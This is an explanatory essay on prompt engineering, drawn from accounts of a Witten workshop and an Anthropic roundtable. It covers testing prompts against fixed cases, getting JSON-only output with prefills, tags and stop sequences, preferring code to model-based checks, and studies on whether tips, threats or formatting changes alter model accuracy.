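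The translation grader is a small example of the problem. Claude noted the errors in its analysis but gave a higher score than the analysis suggested. A prompt writer can still use such an analysis to guess which instruction Claude misunderstood, but has to change the prompt and run it again to check the guess.

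## Testing, ordinary code and the declining use of tricks

Witten calls his work engineering because it proceeds by trial and error. Kennedy reports from the roundtable that Witten saw this as the difference between prompt engineering and merely writing prompts. The method works because a writer can change one sentence, restart the conversation with the model and compare the two responses, which isn't possible with a colleague who remembers the first explanation.

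### Test cases and close reading

Comparing a prompt before and after a change is fair only if the inputs stay the same. At the workshop, Witten had already begun tidying the prompt for Gordie's medication-review chatbot when someone in the audience asked him to run it before and after his changes. According to the transcript of Neuwirth and Witten, he agreed at once, undid his edits and ran the original. The answers were too long, which he might not have noticed if he had kept fixing the punctuation.

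When another person asked how to test a prompt at scale, Witten said they would need "a bunch of test cases". He had asked people to bring inputs that made their prompts fail, which is a good way to start a collection. His colleague Askell looks for inputs that the instructions don't cover. In Kennedy's account, her example is a prompt that gives charts a letter grade and then receives a picture of a goat. According to Chat2Motiom, another summary of the roundtable, she tests a request to extract every row starting with J on data with no such rows, and on no data at all.

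Hershey warned that companies often test with careful, complete questions, while real users make typos and leave out important details. According to BriefRead, the speakers thought a small, well-made set of test cases could reveal more than a large, careless one.

Witten emphasized reading the model's responses. Kennedy quotes him as warning that otherwise "you might not even notice that it's making that mistake". Chat2Motiom gives his example of a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning, to which the model may respond with something more abstract. A developer who only counted correct final answers could miss this, because a model can fail to follow the instruction and still get the answer right.

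Witten wanted his audience to test his own rules too, including the one about putting instructions last. Anthropic's engineers still teach this way of working. In a demonstration in *The prompting playbook*, Vanlar cleaned up an existing prompt before working on particular failures. She used a web app to run test cases and inspect the results of each version. One of her aims was for the model to pass a conversation to a human when necessary, while still giving any information it could.

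### Getting only JSON

The workshop's best example of trial and error came from Dan, the developer whose prompt repeated the instruction to return only JSON. His software used several AI agents in sequence. One wrote unit tests, small programs that check whether other code works, and another reviewed and improved them. The reviewer had to return its changes as JSON so that the next program could read them, and even an introduction like "Here is the JSON" could prevent that.

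Witten couldn't reproduce the failure Dan reported. Dan had mostly tested Claude 3 models. When Witten ran the prompt on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the reply looked like proper JSON but reached the output limit before it was complete. He raised the limit and switched to Claude 3 Haiku, a faster model. Then he deleted the instructions to return only JSON, hoping to provoke the unwanted introduction, and Claude wrote one.

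Witten solved this by copying that introduction into a prefill, after which Claude produced only the data. He compared this to letting a determined child do something and moving on, which can be easier than continuing to argue. Adding the JSON's opening bracket to the prefill made an introduction even less likely. Claude doesn't repeat the bracket, so the developer's program has to put it back before reading the data.

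He also showed a method that lets Claude write its introduction. The prompt asks for the JSON inside tags, and a line of code takes whatever is between them. Combining the two methods gives a prefill like this:

```
Here is the updated JSON:
<json>{
```

Claude completed the data and closed the tag, but then explained its changes. The program could ignore the explanation, though Dan would still pay for the extra words. Witten recommended a stop sequence, a setting that ends the reply as soon as the model produces a chosen text, in this case the closing tag. The Console didn't offer the setting, so he described it without running it.

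Witten had deleted Dan's orders, so his before-and-after run doesn't show that a prefill works better than repeating them. There is still good reason to expect it to, because the model can choose its own first words after an order but not after a prefill.

Someone asked what would happen if the same words went at the end of the instructions instead. Witten said he didn't know and tried it. Claude added a second opening bracket, and he said the attempt had "almost worked, but not quite". Another person suggested ending the instructions with "JSON:", which worked the one time Witten ran it. He accepted that many methods could work but still recommended prefills and tags as the most reliable.

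Developers can no longer follow half of that recommendation, since newer Claude models reject prefills. According to AI Engineer's notes on the Neuwirth and Witten workshop, Anthropic now offers structured outputs, which make the reply follow a schema describing the fields the JSON must contain. But Claude may still refuse the request, or reach the output limit halfway through, as it did on Dan's first run, so a program should check why the reply ended before reading it.

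### Code before prompts

Witten concluded from Dan's problem that, in general, "falling back on code is better than relying on prompts". A simple program does the same thing every time, unlike a model, whose responses can vary unexpectedly. He saw no reason to fill a prompt with instructions about brackets and where to stop if the code was easy to write.

An audience member asked whether, in testing, a second model could judge how well each reply followed the required format. Witten wouldn't use one for that, because a program can check whether text is valid JSON. He compared consulting a model to a pilgrimage to an oracle, which he preferred to avoid when possible. For qualities that are harder to define, such as whether Gordie's chatbot gave a good answer, he thought a model might work as a grader, or a person might have to do it.

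The questioner countered with the example of a summary that has chatty remarks before or after it. Witten suggested putting the summary in tags and using code to check for text outside them. He added that if a program extracts only the tagged summary, the remarks may not matter and the test may be unnecessary. He conceded that a model could grade this case.

Code can't do the whole job, because a valid JSON file may contain a unit test that checks nothing useful, and noticing this takes judgement. Sometimes writing the code also takes more work than it saves. For the design firm that interviewed imaginary customers, Witten proposed writing a separate prompt for each character and having a program send each message to the right one. He said he was answering off the top of his head, since he had little experience with several characters in one prompt. But the firm was using an ordinary chat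 window and would have had to build an application first, so he repaired the existing prompt instead.

Witten gave related advice to a man whose messy spreadsheets held several sets of data on one sheet. Claude often skipped entries or made them up. Witten suggested giving it fewer sheets at a time, only the columns it needed, and smaller questions, but he couldn't get the file into the Console to try this. Ordinary code can also remove the unneeded columns, so Claude has less irrelevant material to deal with.

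### What counts as a trick

A wording is a trick if it adds no information about the task. One way to check is to imagine showing the words to a capable newcomer and asking what they learned about the job. They would learn nothing about how to grade a translation from a threat or the offer of a $200 tip. Both are also usually lies, which Askell advised against at the roundtable.

Capital letters and exclamation marks are harder to classify as clear communication or tricks. Putting one of a prompt's eight rules in capitals shows a newcomer which rule matters most, but putting all eight in capitals conveys only annoyance. Witten said that emphasis affects a model much as it affects people, and that writing "This is extremely important" also has an effect. An audience member doubted this after looking at code for Claude's tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, because exclamation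 marks seemed to merge into the words beside them. Witten replied only that, in his experience, the responses were different. That isn't strong evidence, but the merging doesn't refute him, since a word with an exclamation mark attached may be a different token from the word alone.

When someone asked whether yelling would help stop the model from adding explanations after the JSON, Witten said it probably would, but that he didn't yell much. The capitals he had just typed were a parody of a frustrated prompt engineer.

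"Think step by step" is a trick under the strict definition, because it isn't specific to the task. Unlike offering the model a tip, it is known to work by getting the model to reason before it answers. Telling a grader to list every translation error before choosing a score isn't a trick, because the instruction specifies what to look for.

A prefill can be either clear communication or a trick. One that begins a summary with a list of quotations shows what the response should contain. Dan's prefill added no information about the task, because the prompt already specified JSON. It worked around Claude's habit of writing introductions, so by this definition it was a trick, even though Witten presented it as good engineering. He seems to have minded tricks less when they were simple and reliable.

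### Whether models still respond to tricks

According to Kennedy, Witten said at the roundtable that people would need fewer hacks as models improved. A related explanation from the discussion is that when a phrase reliably produces better answers, developers can train the next model to give such answers without it. BriefRead places this explanation in the chapter that starts at 56:51. Neither BriefRead nor *Prompt Engineering 101*, a set of notes by adamknight that closely follows the same discussion, names the speaker, so it is safer to credit the roundtable than Witten. The notes limit the explanation to "common tasks", so it may not apply to unusual tasks where a model has had no such training.

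"Think step by step" fits the explanation well, since the newest Claude models reason before they answer whether or not the prompt asks them to. The speakers also discussed what might replace tricks. According to BriefRead, one suggestion was to give the model the research paper on a technique, which treats the model as a reader who can learn from the full account.

Explanations can become unnecessary too. One man at the workshop used to have to explain a lot to Claude, but could now paste in a program's long error report with no other context and get a fix. When he asked whether this counted as prompt engineering, Witten said it sounded more like "the model being good". The error report already contained the facts Claude needed, and Claude had become better at using them.

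Meincke and colleagues (2025) tested tips and threats more directly in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you — but will you care?* Google co-founder Sergey Brin had said in May 2025 that models tend to do better when people threaten them. The researchers gave five models from Google and OpenAI 198 graduate-level science questions and 100 engineering questions, and ran each question 25 times with each wording. The tips offered ranged from a thousand dollars to a trillion, and the threats included punching the model and kicking a puppy. In general, neither tips nor threats made a significant difference to overall accuracy.

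These results support Witten's advice, but they don't show that anyone trained the tricks into the models. A phrase that never worked would give the same result. Li and colleagues had earlier reported in *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli* (2023) that emotional phrases, such as telling the model that the answer was very important to the user's career, produced average relative gains of 8% on one group of tasks and 115% on another. Witten would predict the decline between the two studies, but they used different questions as well as different models, so it may have other causes. Neither study tested Claude.

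Meincke and colleagues also found that changing the wording could raise accuracy by up to 36% on some individual questions and lower it by up to 35% on others. Chance probably accounts for part of this. If a model gets a question right half the time, two sets of 25 runs will differ by 28 percentage points or more about once in every 15 comparisons, even with identical prompts. The researchers compared hundreds of questions under several wordings, so they were bound to see some large differences by chance. Any real effects were also impossible to predict, so they can't support general advice.

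### Small changes that still alter results

The best evidence against Witten's view concerns minor formatting changes rather than tricks such as threats. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar and colleagues (2023) varied the spacing, capital letters, punctuation between parts of a prompt and similar details without changing the meaning. The accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, a fairly small model from Meta, still varied by up to 76 percentage points on a single task. A capable human reader would hardly notice the differences, so clear communication can't explain the result.

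Some of this sensitivity may come from how researchers mark the answers. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. Much of the variation came from rigid scoring methods, which could reject a correct answer for unexpected phrasing. When another model judged the meaning of the answers instead, the scores varied much less. This complicates Witten's preference for code, which works well for checking whether an answer is in the required format but poorly for checking whether a freely worded answer is correct.

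Witten could also reply that sensitivity to wording is a reason to test prompts, which he recommended anyway. Nobody could have guessed the best punctuation for LLaMA-2-13B in advance, and the best choice for one model often does little for another. A developer who finds that a comma helps should keep it and rerun the test cases when the model changes.

Witten's view could, however, become impossible to disprove. If every wording that works is later judged to have contained information, then tricks never work by definition. A recent example shows how easily this can happen. Willison (2026) shares guidance on how Claude Fable 5.2 behaved in Anthropic's tests on small coding tasks. When the prompt didn't specify who owned the code, or presented it as someone else's, Claude tended to add to the existing structure, even if that meant duplicating code. When the prompt described the code as Claude's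 own, Claude often merged the duplicates and sometimes made related fixes that nobody had requested.

Witten could say that telling Claude it owns the code gives it information, because an owner may reorganise code that a visitor should leave alone. That is plausible, but the recommended wording also tells Claude that it is the code's long-term maintainer, which usually isn't true. Developers could test this explanation by replacing that wording with plain permission to merge duplicated code and fix related problems. If Claude then did the same work, the permission was the useful part, but if it did less, the claim of ownership had an effect that the information alone couldn't explain.
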